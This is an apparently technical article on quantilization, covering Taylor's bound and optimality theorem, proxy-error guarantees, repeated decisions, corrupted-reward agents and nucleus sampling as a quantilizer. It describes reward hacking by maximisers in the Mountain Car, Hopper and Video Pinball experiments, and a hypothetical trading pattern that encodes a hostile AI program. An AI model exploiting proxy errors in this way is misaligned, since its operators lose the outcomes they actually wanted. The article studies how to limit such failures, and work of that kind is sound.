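Carey extended the guarantee to proxies that sometimes underrate an action, as long as they never do so by more than a known amount b. Let k be the most by which the proxy overrates actions on average under the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected true worth is then at least

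(mean proxy score) − k/q − b × (1 − q)/q.

The proof defines an action's cost as b minus the amount by which the proxy underrates that action. This cost is never negative, so the original bound applies. The proxy underrates the detailed answer by 1 point and overrates the flattering one by 8, so b is 1 and k is 0.1 × 8 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.5. For q = 0.4, the guarantee is 7.5 − 1.25 − 1.5 = 4.75, while the actual mean is 6.25. For q = 1, the guarantee is 5.5, the highest for any q. Someone who knew only b and k would therefore do best to imitate, even though q = 0.4 gives better results here.

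### Why the bound requires quantilizing

Many other rules satisfy a bound of the same form. Gillen considers any rule that multiplies each base probability by a weight L(a), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Such a rule increases any base probability by at most a factor of the highest weight divided by the average weight under the base distribution, so the expected hidden cost can grow by no more than that factor.

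For example, a rule could weight each of the three answers by its proxy score. The highest weight is 9 and the average is 6, so no answer becomes more than 1.5 times as likely. The rule's mean proxy score is 6.3. A quantilizer with q = 2/3 has the same limit but a higher mean proxy score, 6.5. It returns the three answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15.

Taylor's optimality theorem states that no rule can beat the quantilizer in this comparison. Suppose that a rule P must keep its expected hidden cost within 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the non-negative costs turn out to be. The proof first shows that P must respect the same limit as the quantilizer for every single action. Pick any action a*, and consider the case where it has a hidden cost of 1 and every other action has none. The expected cost is then P(a*) under the rule and D(a*) under the base distribution,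 so the requirement becomes

P(a*) ≤ D(a*)/q.

This works for each action in turn. An action that the base distribution never takes must have probability zero.

The remaining step is to find the rule with the highest mean proxy score within these limits. If a rule gives some probability to an action while a higher-scoring action is still below its limit, moving probability to the higher-scoring action raises the mean. The best rule therefore fills the limits from the top of the ranking down until the probabilities add up to one. Each limit is 1/q times the base probability, so this happens when the chosen actions cover a fraction q of the base distribution. This rule is by definition a q-quantilizer, and it is unique except for how it divides probability among actions that tie at the threshold.

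The theorem also shows a flaw in some obvious compromises between imitating and maximising. For example, a system could add a bonus to the proxy score for actions that are likely under the base distribution, then pick the action with the highest total. *When to use quantilization* argues that such a system tends to settle on one fixed action. If actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, any exact action has zero probability under the base distribution. All the hidden cost could then fall on the chosen action without raising the base distribution's expected cost, so the possible loss has no limit.

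One commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* considers the optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's work. Staying close to a trusted distribution is not unusual, since developers who train chatbots on human ratings already penalise KL divergence from a starting model. The theorem shows that quantilizing in particular is the method to use when people can specify a safe distribution but know nothing about the hidden costs except that they are never negative.

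### The worst case for an imperfect proxy

A second interpretation of the same mathematics treats the proxy as an estimate of true value. Suppose the estimate's mean error over the base distribution is at most k, but nobody knows where the errors are. A cautious designer might then look for the rule with the highest expected true value in the worst case.

To find the worst case, imagine an opponent who sees the rule and then distributes the errors. The opponent would never make an action better than its proxy score, since that would help the designer, so every error is a hidden cost. The most damaging choice is to put all of it on the action with the largest probability ratio. If that ratio is t, the action can have a hidden cost of k/D(a) without breaking the limit on the mean error, and the rule's expected loss is

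P(a) × k/D(a) = t × k.

The rule's guaranteed true value is therefore its mean proxy score minus t × k. By the optimality theorem, a quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest mean proxy score for any given t. So the best rule overall is a quantilizer, and we only have to choose q.

Suppose the base distribution's actions have proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and k is 0.5. The top fraction q has a mean score of 100 − 50q, so the guarantee is 100 − 50q − 0.5/q.

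| q | Mean proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

The best choice is q = 0.1. A 0.01-quantilizer gains only 4.5 points of proxy score over the 0.1-quantilizer and risks another 45 points of hidden cost, so it guarantees no more than imitation does. In this example, the best q for any k up to 50 is the square root of k/50. If the proxy is less accurate, with k = 2, the best q is 0.2, which guarantees 80. At k = 50, the best choice is to imitate, and the guarantee falls to zero. With an even worse proxy, imitation's guarantee is negative, so a system should do nothing if that option is available and has a value of zero.

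Whether quantilization is useful depends on how the proxy scores are distributed, as well as on the proxy's error. If all actions have nearly the same proxy score, *When to use quantilization* recommends imitation, because selecting for higher scores would gain little. Quantilization is useful when the base distribution contains fairly common actions that score much better than its average.

Gillen considers this a better way to set q than starting from a limit on acceptable cost, because designers do not know the cost function or how much cost is too much. They can estimate the proxy's error by comparing the proxy with people's judgements on held-out examples. Statistical theory then gives an upper limit on the average error that holds with high probability. The examples must come from the quantilizer's base distribution.

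### Should a quantilizer also drop the highest scores?

A quantilizer keeps the actions with very high scores, which seems odd if those scores are the most suspicious. A designer could instead draw from the actions between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the action at the 99th percentile.

If the proxy is accurate on average, both changes weaken the guarantee. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 90. Suppose the rule drops the top 1% and draws from the next 9%. The mean proxy score falls from 95 to 94.5, and the largest probability ratio rises from 10 to 11.1 because the rule now draws from 9% of the base distribution instead of 10%. The guarantee is 94.5 − 5.6 = 88.9. Extending the range downwards to cover a full 10% brings the ratio back to 10, but the mean score drops to 94 and the guarantee is 89.

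Excluding the top-ranked actions doesn't help because the assumption doesn't specify where the errors are. An opponent who knew the rule avoided the top 1% would put the hidden harm just below it. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* makes the same point about a rule that draws from the 85th to the 95th percentile, expecting bad actions there too in most cases.

Always taking the 99th-percentile action is much worse than drawing at random. With a million equally likely actions, that one action can do 500,000 units of hidden harm while the average stays at 0.5. Drawing at random protects against this because no action is certain to be picked, so the opponent can't concentrate the harm on one that is.

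The answer changes if the designer knows that errors are more common among high scores. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is truly worth 100 and scores 100, while one in 1,000 is worth nothing but scores 100 because of a measurement error. An action that scores 100 is then ten times as likely to be worthless as excellent, and its expected true value is about 9.1. If scores of 90 are reliable, an action that scores 90 is a better choice.

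*AISC team report* studied such cases by assuming one distribution for true values and another for errors, then calculating the expected true value for each proxy score. When both distributions came from the same family of bell-shaped curves, the expected value usually kept rising with the score. The exceptions were cases in which very large errors were common compared with very large true values. When the typical size of the error varied from action to action, a moderate proxy score had the highest expected value, because an extreme score mostly indicated an action with a large error. When the errors came from three sources with different averages, the expected value rose and fell several times, so some middling scores were also misleading.

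A designer who knew these distributions exactly should always choose the action with the highest expected true value instead of drawing at random. But *AISC team report* also found that a mistaken estimate of the distributions can bring back the original problem, because the system then maximises another imperfect proxy. Extreme errors are especially hard to learn about because they are rare in any sample from the base distribution.

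Gillen's proposal assumes more information than the average error alone, but less than complete information. The system has a probability density over the plausible true values of each action, and a limit on how badly these densities fit the truth on average over the base distribution. For some invented examples, Gillen calculated the rule with the best worst case. It was often a quantilizer, but it cut off the upper end where the estimates were too uncertain. The standard quantilizer is therefore optimal for one kind of information about the proxy, a limit on its average error.

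### Targeted impact

The bound weakens in proportion to 1/q, so a stronger quantilizer always has a weaker guarantee. Taylor proposed targeted impact as a possible way around this trade-off. In MIRI's summary, the designer specifies a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has a low impact, without requiring a low impact overall. The quantilizer could then get more of the benefits of a maximiser without a proportional increase in harm.

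In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) could not see where the improvement comes from. Taylor's argument ends with the same condition as the ordinary quantilizer, so it seems to produce the same rule. Jermyn allows that this may be a misunderstanding, but otherwise finds that whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

The quantilizer's rule can be loosened for any part of the output that is assumed to be harmless. Suppose a system designs a computer chip and writes a message to the engineers, and only the message can do harm. The proof of the bound then requires a limit on the probability of each message, but not on the probability of each design. The system could pick the best possible design to go with each message, even one that the base distribution would almost never produce, and the expected harm would still be at most 1/q times the base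 distribution's. If a design could hide a flaw that lets an attacker in, the bound would not cover that harm.

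## When does the quantilizer's guarantee fail?

Taylor's bound covers a single decision and assumes that the proxy leaves out only harm. It also needs a base distribution whose average hidden harm is acceptable to people. When one of these assumptions is false, a quantilizer can do much more damage than expected from the factor of 1/q, or do worse than simple imitation. Some of these failures can be at least partly fixed.

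### Benefits that the proxy leaves out

Carey divides the true worth of an action into two parts:

U*(a) = U(a) + I(a).

U is the proxy score, and I is the omitted value, which covers everything people care about that the proxy doesn't count. I is negative when the harms it covers outweigh the benefits. The designer doesn't know I, but assumes that its average under the base distribution is at least −k, because teachers may forget to mention a requirement but will mostly respect it while demonstrating the task. For example, someone who teaches a robot to clear a table may never mention breakages but will break very few plates.

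The best rule is again the one with the highest guaranteed mean true worth. The choice depends on how good and how bad the omitted values can get. The table applies this test to the three replies about a business plan, which have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and proxy scores of 5, 7 and 9. Here k is 0.5 and the true values are unknown.

| Limit on omitted value | Imitate | 0.4-quantilizer | Maximise |
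|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 4 |
| Never below −3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Never below −8 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| No limit | 5.5 | none | none |

The first row is Taylor's original setting, where the quantilizer has the best guarantee. Quantilizing is also best when omitted values can be positive up to a known ceiling, although the best q may then be 1, which is imitation.

The result reverses if the omitted values have a lower bound but no upper bound. The 0.4-quantilizer never returns the plain answer, so an opponent who sets the omitted values can give that answer a large hidden benefit and set the other two to the lower bound, while keeping the average under the base distribution acceptable. With a lower bound of −3, the quantilizer scores 7.5 − 3 = 4.5 and a maximiser scores 9 − 3 = 6. Imitation still scores 5.5 because it returns the plain answer as often as the base distribution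 does.

Carey proves that no rule's guarantee can exceed both the imitator's and the maximiser's by splitting any rule into a share that imitates and a remainder. The rule's guarantee is then at most a weighted average of those two guarantees, so it cannot exceed the larger. In the published theorem, Carey makes the stronger claim that no rule can guarantee more than the smaller of the two, but the maximiser in the second row is a counterexample.

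If hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. Any other rule picks some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. Suppose the plain answer has a hidden benefit of 100 and the flattering one a hidden harm of 600. Under the base distribution these cancel, since 0.6 × 100 = 0.1 × 600. The 0.4-quantilizer never returns the plain answer and returns the flattering one a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 150. If both values were a thousand times larger, the base average would still be zero, but the quantilizer's average loss would be 150,000.

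Selecting for a high proxy score can unintentionally remove a benefit that the proxy doesn't measure. Suppose nurses chat with patients and occasionally notice a symptom that nobody had reported. If the proxy counts only patients seen per hour, the top-scoring tenth of working days will include little chatting, and nurses will notice fewer of these symptoms. People who notice the loss can stop the system and add the benefit to the proxy, but this works only if they know about the benefit and can reverse the loss.

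### Ordinary actions with large distant effects

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This can happen because even routine actions can have enormous consequences through long chains of events.

The difficulty is that the bound includes harms without subtracting benefits. Taylor suggests defining an action's hidden cost as the amount by which it is worse than doing nothing, or zero if it is better. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions eventually do a million units of good and the rest do a million units of harm. Their average effect is zero, but their average hidden cost is 500,000, because each good action counts as zero.

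A quantilizer with q = 0.5 may then have an expected hidden cost of up to a million, which it reaches if it selects exactly the harmful half. The bound still holds, since the cost has only doubled. But the average effect has gone from zero to a loss of a million, because the selected half lacks the benefit that offset the harm in the base distribution.

This outcome requires a link between the proxy and the distant effects, because otherwise good and bad effects still cancel among the selected actions. Such a link is easy to imagine. For example, a proxy that counts this year's harvest would favour farming methods that exhaust the soil. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice and whether designers could reduce it.

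### Choosing the base distribution and q

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The picked apple is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has inspected it. But the essay asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk. It warns that stronger selection will seem to improve performance until it fails, possibly suddenly.

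For example, suppose one action in a thousand exploits an error in the proxy, and these actions have the highest scores. A quantilizer picks one of them 1% of the time at q = 0.1, 10% of the time at q = 0.01, and every time at q = 0.001. The mean proxy score rises as q falls. Someone who tried a few decisions at each of the first two settings could easily see no failures at 0.1 and few or none at 0.01, and conclude that an even smaller q was safe.

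A very accurate model of human behavior can also be a poor base distribution, because it may put almost all the probability on one action and leave a quantilizer little to select from unless q is tiny. One suggestion is to vary the circumstances in the prediction, such as the order in which the person sees the options. This produces more candidates, but actions that people take only in odd circumstances may be less trustworthy.

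A limit on selection can still be useful when the right limit is unknown. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable maximiser causes a catastrophe unless people specify the proxy in an astronomical amount of detail. It also proves that, however little information people can give, some proxy improves on present performance if a penalty keeps the system close enough to its starting distribution of policies. This requires some policies in that distribution to be better than others. A designer still has to find a suitable proxy and limit, because the theorem only proves that they exist.

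### Repeated decisions

A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Over n separate decisions, these limits multiply, so a particular sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely.

Taylor illustrates this with two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The base distribution is uniform, and q is one eighth. A system can quantilize each game separately, so that both numbers are at least 0.875. It can also rank pairs by their total and draw from the top eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

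| Method | Pairs it can choose | Largest probability ratio | Mean total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | all | 1 | 1.00 |
| Quantilize the pair | total of at least 1.5 | 8 | 1.67 |
| Quantilize each game | both at least 0.875 | 64 | 1.88 |

Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 attempts. Quantilizing the pair raises the chance to one in eight, which multiplies the expected harm by 8. Quantilizing each game separately makes the harm certain, which multiplies the expected harm by 64.

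With ten games, separate quantilization can make a sequence about a billion times as likely, while ranking whole sequences makes no sequence more than 8 times as likely. But the safer method raises the mean total from 5 to only about 6.5, compared with 9.4 for separate quantilization.

Quantilizing each decision separately keeps the original guarantee if each decision has its own cost and the total cost is their sum. The expected cost of each decision then rises by at most a factor of 1/q, and so does the expected total. In the two games, this would require that the harm from the first number not depend on the second.

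Taylor's share-trading example shows how badly that assumption can fail. Every minute, an AI system buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the record happens to be the code of a hostile AI system, the computer launches that system.

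Each trade in that sequence is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the base distribution would produce any particular sequence of a million trades with a probability of only one in 2 to the power of a million. The harm comes entirely from the pattern of trades, so assuming that costs add up across trades would wrongly suggest that the trader is at most twice as dangerous as one who flips a coin.

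A system that quantilized each trade separately would not produce this program, because no trade scores higher for being part of the sequence. Taylor's example shows that summed costs are not a general test of safety, but separate quantilization may still be harmless in most cases. Taylor posed the open problem of finding a better test that would permit ordinary separate quantilization but forbid the encoded program.

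### Quantilizing a whole policy

The most direct repair is to treat a complete plan as one action. If the base distribution consists of plans that people would make, a one-in-a-million quantilizer chooses from the best millionth of them, and the original bound covers the whole plan. This takes a lot of computation, because the system has to draw about a million plans to find one that qualifies. A fixed plan also cannot respond to events, so the system should instead rank policies, which are rules for acting in every possible situation.

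Drawing at random from high-scoring policies offers little protection if most of them exploit the same error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that receive a false reward in a few states of their environment. If one faulty state gives a very high reward and many routes lead to it, the top-scoring policies may all visit that state. Taylor's theorem still holds in this case, but a base distribution that gives every route equal weight is flawed because it already visits the faulty state often.

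Everitt and colleagues therefore randomise over states. In their simplest version, the agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that one of 1,000 states is faulty, and that, for any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states have an observed reward of δ or more. With δ = 0.968, at least 32 states qualify, so the chance of picking the faulty one is at most about 3%. The mean true reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94.

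This guarantee requires that the agent can reach every state and stay there. For other environments, Everitt and colleagues define an agent that draws from policies whose rewards come from separate groups of states. Its bound is weak if the agent must spend most of its time travelling between rewarding states. They offer this agent for theoretical purposes only, because it requires estimates for every policy that depends only on the current state.

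They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 squares. One faulty square reported a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9 each, and the empty squares were worth 0.1. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action and usually takes the best one. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The last column gives the expected reward if the agent chooses evenly between the faulty square and the goal squares.

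| Goal squares | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the faulty square. The quantilizing agents did much better with two or four goals, with results close to those of an even choice. With one goal, however, the agents with the two higher thresholds ended up on the faulty square far more than half the time. The definition of the agent does not account for this, because all three thresholds admit the same squares and so should give similar results.

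Another repair limits how much time a policy spends in each state. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a model with a fixed list of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let σ be a trusted reference policy. The repair chooses the policy that maximises

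(mean reward under π) − η × (largest value of Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)),

where η is the highest average hidden penalty that the reference policy might be incurring. The second term is the worst-case loss from the single-decision argument, with shares of time in place of probabilities.

As an example, a warehouse robot can wait, carry goods along the normal route, or take a shortcut across the loading bay. The rewards are 0, 5 and 8, and η is 0.2. If the robot can divide its time freely, the results are:

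| Policy | Waiting | Normal route | Shortcut | Mean reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Best guarantee | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5.3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Maximiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 100 | −12 |

The policy with the best guarantee draws its time from the top tenth of the reference policy's time, as a 0.1-quantilizer would. In most environments, a robot cannot divide its time freely. For example, it may have to wait at a gate before every crossing. The best policy is then no longer a top fraction, but a program can still compute it in time polynomial in the size of the model.

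The method compares the fraction of time spent in each state instead of sequences of actions, so the largest ratio no longer multiplies with every step. But it assumes that harm belongs to individual states and adds up over time. The share-trading program breaks this assumption. Including the full record of trades in each state would restore the protection, but the model would then need more states than any computer could list.

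The calculation also requires a known model of the environment. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a related method that learns from experience instead. It estimates how often the policy takes each action in each state, constructs the worst-case reward from those estimates, and updates the policy to do better under that reward. The paper's theorem guarantees progress towards a policy that small adjustments cannot improve, but a very different policy might still be better.

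### Keeping to a randomised policy

An agent that quantilizes its whole policy must also keep following that policy as events unfold. An agent with an ordinary score has a reason to abandon it, because a random choice is optimal only if every option it might select is optimal. The agent would therefore do at least as well by rewriting itself to take the top-scoring action.

The LessWrong essay *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* replaces the single proxy score with a set of possible true goals and judges each policy by its worst result across the set. If the set contains every goal whose average distance from the proxy under the base distribution is below some limit, the best policy is to quantilize. The agent then randomises because doing so best serves its own objective.

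The agent still has to update this objective correctly. Suppose it has two possible goals, A and B, and a coin toss will determine what it can do next. It plans to serve A after heads and B after tails. The chosen goal gets 10 points and the other gets none, so each averages 5. After heads, an agent that considered only the present would see that B gets nothing under this plan, so it would prefer to split its effort and give each goal 3 points. If it did the same after tails, both goals would average 3 instead of 5.

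The essay's update rule prevents this by crediting B with what it would have received after tails. Judged from the start, an agent that follows the rule does at least as well as one that switches to any other objective. But the rule requires the agent to know what it would have done in situations that never arose.

A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* objects that the hard part is the assumed limit on the proxy's error. If that limit is reliable, the commenter argues, Taylor's answer to the delegation problem already works for a standard quantilizer. Otherwise, policies that create maximisers may fill most of the top fraction.

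### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. The last column shows roughly how many demonstrations remain in the top 1%.

| Task | Proxy | True aim | Demonstrations | Kept at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | distance to the right at each step | reach the finish quickly | 901 | 9 |
| Hopper | average forward lean | keep going and move forward | 3,835 | 38 |
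| Video Pinball | game score | game score without trapping the ball | 380 | 4 |

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. In Video Pinball, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. The true objective includes a penalty for this.

For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q (0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01) and trained a neural network to imitate those demonstrations. Carey also trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and a maximiser by reinforcement learning on the proxy.

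The maximisers scored well on the proxy and badly on the true aim in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better on the true aim than the maximisers in every task, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator. The other Hopper quantilizers did not improve on the imitator substantially, and the quantilizers in the other two tasks did somewhat worse than it.

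Video Pinball should have been the most favourable task, because it was the only one in which the omitted value could never be positive. Taylor's guarantee therefore applied there but not in Hopper. However, the guarantee only limits losses and does not ensure that a quantilizer improves on imitation.

The networks also only approximated the rules in the theorem. Carey notes that the networks learned from a sample of the base distribution, and that a network's behavior may differ from the demonstrations it imitates. In Video Pinball, the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell, so selecting better games did not reliably produce better play. At q = 0.01, the network had only about four games to learn from.

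In Hopper, human demonstrations with more forward lean also tended to perform better, so ranking by the proxy also selected better runs. The theorem does not account for this advantage. In Mountain Car, a smaller q raised the proxy score but not true performance. A car that finishes early stops accumulating distance, so the ranking may have favoured slow runs.

The Hopper networks also used the average of their predicted distribution over each joint's movements at each step, instead of sampling from it. If half the demonstrators pushed a joint forwards and half pushed it backwards, the average would be no push, which none of them had chosen. Taylor's limit on probability ratios does not cover such actions, so the guarantee did not apply to the system that produced the method's best result.

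## Is nucleus sampling a quantilizer, and what does it promise about a whole answer?

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a score and a fraction q. Suppose the base distribution is the model's next-token distribution, each token's score is its own probability, and q equals p. The quantilizer ranks the tokens from most to least likely and draws from the top fraction p of the probability mass. Nucleus sampling does the same, except for the weight it gives to the last token admitted.

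In the breakfast example with p = 0.85, both rules keep toast, eggs, cereal and fruit. The first three total 0.82, so the quantilizer counts only 0.03 of fruit's 0.08, while nucleus sampling counts all of it.

| Token | Model | Quantilizer, q = 0.85 | Nucleus, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 0.50 | 0.588 | 0.556 |
| eggs | 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| cereal | 0.12 | 0.141 | 0.133 |
| fruit | 0.08 | 0.035 | 0.089 |

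At this step, nucleus sampling is exactly a quantilizer with q equal to the retained mass, 0.90. No token can become more than 1/p times as likely, or about 1.05 times for p = 0.95, so by Taylor's quantilizer theorem the expected hidden cost of a single token can't grow by more than that factor. If a program applies temperature first, both limits are relative to the temperature-adjusted distribution.

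The derivation also covers other truncation rules. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) points out that almost every rule in use keeps only the most probable tokens. Each of these rules is a quantilizer at every step, with q equal to the retained mass, but most set no useful lower limit on that mass. Locally typical sampling can drop the most probable tokens, but the derivation still applies if the score is how close a token's surprisal is to the entropy.

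The optimisation scheme of Ji and colleagues takes the set of allowed tokens as given. Taylor's optimality theorem also shows which tokens to include. Among all rules that make no token more than 1/Z times as likely as under the original model, where Z is the retained mass, the one that keeps the most likely tokens has the highest average token probability. This limit therefore determines both the set and the rescaling. However, the rule maximises how predictable the next token is, which users seldom want for its own sake.

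RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, says models like GPT-3 can be seen as quantilizers for a different reason. They generate human-like text, and q is the chance that a human would have written the prompt. If people write a prompt once in a billion texts, a model that always starts from it can make a harmful continuation up to a billion times as common as it is in human writing. Truncation multiplies this limit by a further factor.

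### How the limit grows with length

For any text whose tokens all fall inside the kept sets, the probability ratio between nucleus sampling and plain sampling is

1 / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

where Z₁ to Zₙ are the retained masses at the n steps. Every other text has a ratio of zero. Since each retained mass is at least p, the ratio can be as high as (1/p)ⁿ:

| Length in tokens | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
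|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 169 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10²² | 23,000 |

The limits for each token multiply, just as they do when a system quantilizes each of Taylor's number games separately. Suppose plain sampling produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts. At p = 0.95, the upper limit on that probability rises to one in 5,900 for a 100-token answer. From 270 tokens on, the limit exceeds one, so it no longer restricts the probability at all. A quantilizer that ranked complete answers and kept the top 95% would make a harmful answer at most 1.05 times as likely as under plain sampling, whatever the answer's length. To keep that ratio below 2 for a 1,000-token answer, nucleus sampling would need a p of at least about 0.9993.

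A text can reach the limit. Suppose an assistant has made a mistake, and at every later token the model gives a probability of 0.95 to carrying on and 0.05 to starting a correction. Under plain sampling, about one answer in 169 goes 100 tokens without starting a correction. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 removes the correction at every step, so no answer ever corrects the mistake. The repetition loops that Hewitt and colleagues studied are a real example of this problem.

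Most texts stay well below the limit. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, stress that the retained mass is often much larger than p, since the last token admitted can overshoot the target by a wide margin. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured the average retained mass of five open models on human-written text. The last two columns compare the limit for 100 tokens with the ratio if every step retained the average mass:

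| p | Average retained mass | Limit, 100 tokens | Ratio at the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 38,000 | 4,200 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 169 | 59 |

The ratios in the last column are rough. Steps with a low retained mass affect the product more than the average suggests, which raises the ratio. But a model's own text is usually more predictable than human text, so its retained masses may be higher and the ratio lower. Even at an average of 0.96, a 1,000-token answer would have a ratio of about 5 × 10¹⁷.

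### Rescaling each step or the whole text

Nucleus sampling gives texts different probabilities from conditioning, which means sampling from the plain model and discarding any text with a token outside the kept sets. Kempton and Burrell show this with the words "The cat sat on" and a rule that keeps two words at each of the next two steps. The first word can be "a" (probability 0.1) or "the" (0.3).

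| Continuation | Model | Rescaled at each step | Conditioned on the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a fence" | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| "a" and another word | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| "the" and its likeliest next word | 0.18 | 0.563 | 0.692 |
| "the" and its second-likeliest next word | 0.06 | 0.188 | 0.231 |

The four continuations have a total probability of 0.26, so conditioning makes each of them 1/0.26, or 3.8, times as likely. Stepwise rescaling raises some more than others, because it picks the first word without taking into account how much of what normally follows is forbidden. The first step multiplies the probabilities of both "a" and "the" by 2.5. The kept words after "a" hold only 0.2 of the probability, so the second step multiplies theirs by 5, compared with 1.25 for the words after "the". Together, the two steps make "a fence" 12.5 times as likely and the continuations with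 "the" only 3.1 times as likely.

Conditioning has the lowest possible maximum ratio for a given collection of allowed texts. Their total probability has to rise from 0.26 to 1, so at least one text must become at least 3.8 times as likely. But the guarantee is still weak for long answers, because the ratio under conditioning is one divided by the chance that plain sampling stays inside the kept sets at every step. If the kept set held 0.96 of the probability at each step, that chance would be one in 59 for 100 tokens and one in 5 × 10¹⁷ for 1,000. A program that discarded every text that left the kept sets would need an average of about 59 attempts to produce a 100-token answer and 5 × 10¹⁷ to produce a 1,000-token answer.

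Kempton and Burrell measured how unequally stepwise rescaling treats different texts. They had Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, write 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts for each rule, and calculated how much more the rescaling had favoured one text in a pair than the other. They chose settings of top-k and nucleus sampling that retained about the same mass on average. The table gives the factor for the median pair:

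| Matched settings | Top-k | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| k = 5, p = 0.65 | 18,000 | 98 |
| k = 50, p = 0.88 | 26 | 2.6 |
| k = 150, p = 0.95 | 6.6 | 1.4 |

Nucleus sampling comes closer to conditioning than top-k does, because its retained mass is always between p and 1, while that of top-k can fall much lower in an uncertain context. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, proved that the KL divergence between the stepwise and conditioned versions of nucleus sampling is at most n × ln(1/p) for texts of up to n tokens. For some language models, the divergence does grow in proportion to the length of the text. At p = 0.95 and 100 tokens, the bound is 5.13, the natural logarithm of 169.

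In experiments by Gareev and colleagues, conditioning didn't produce better text than stepwise rescaling. They approximated conditioning for four Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, by repeatedly proposing texts and accepting or rejecting them. With p = 0.95, the largest model's MAUVE score was 0.49 under stepwise rescaling and 0.17 under conditioning. Conditioning favoured short texts, which have fewer tokens that could fall outside the kept sets. It also produced more repetition. A repetitive passage usually has a high retained mass, so stepwise rescaling raises its probability less than that of other text, whereas conditioning raises the probability of every allowed text by the same factor.

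Kempton and Burrell reached the opposite conclusion. When they fixed the length of texts at 15 tokens, conditioned sampling produced text with a higher model probability than stepwise sampling did at the same level of variety. They attribute the other study's result mainly to length, since its two methods produced texts that differed in length by up to a factor of four. Model probability is a weak measure of quality, so their result doesn't show which method's text people would prefer.

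### Different wording, similar results

A large probability ratio doesn't have to mean a large change in what the answers say. Khanbayov and Kurban compare two truncation rules by running them side by side. The program draws a token from the rule with the larger kept set. If the other rule also allows that token, both texts use it; if not, the stricter rule draws again and the texts part ways. At each step, the chance of parting is

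1 − (smaller retained mass) / (larger retained mass).

At each step, plain sampling has probability 1 − Z of choosing a token that nucleus sampling excludes, where Z is the total probability of the tokens nucleus sampling keeps. If Z were always 0.96, about 98% of texts from plain sampling would include at least one excluded token within the first 100 tokens.

Even close values of p often produce different texts. When Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered school mathematics problems, nucleus sampling at p = 0.98 and p = 0.99 produced different texts in about 44% of 256-token runs. Some of these runs differed only in text that the model wrote after it had finished answering. Accuracy differed by only 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

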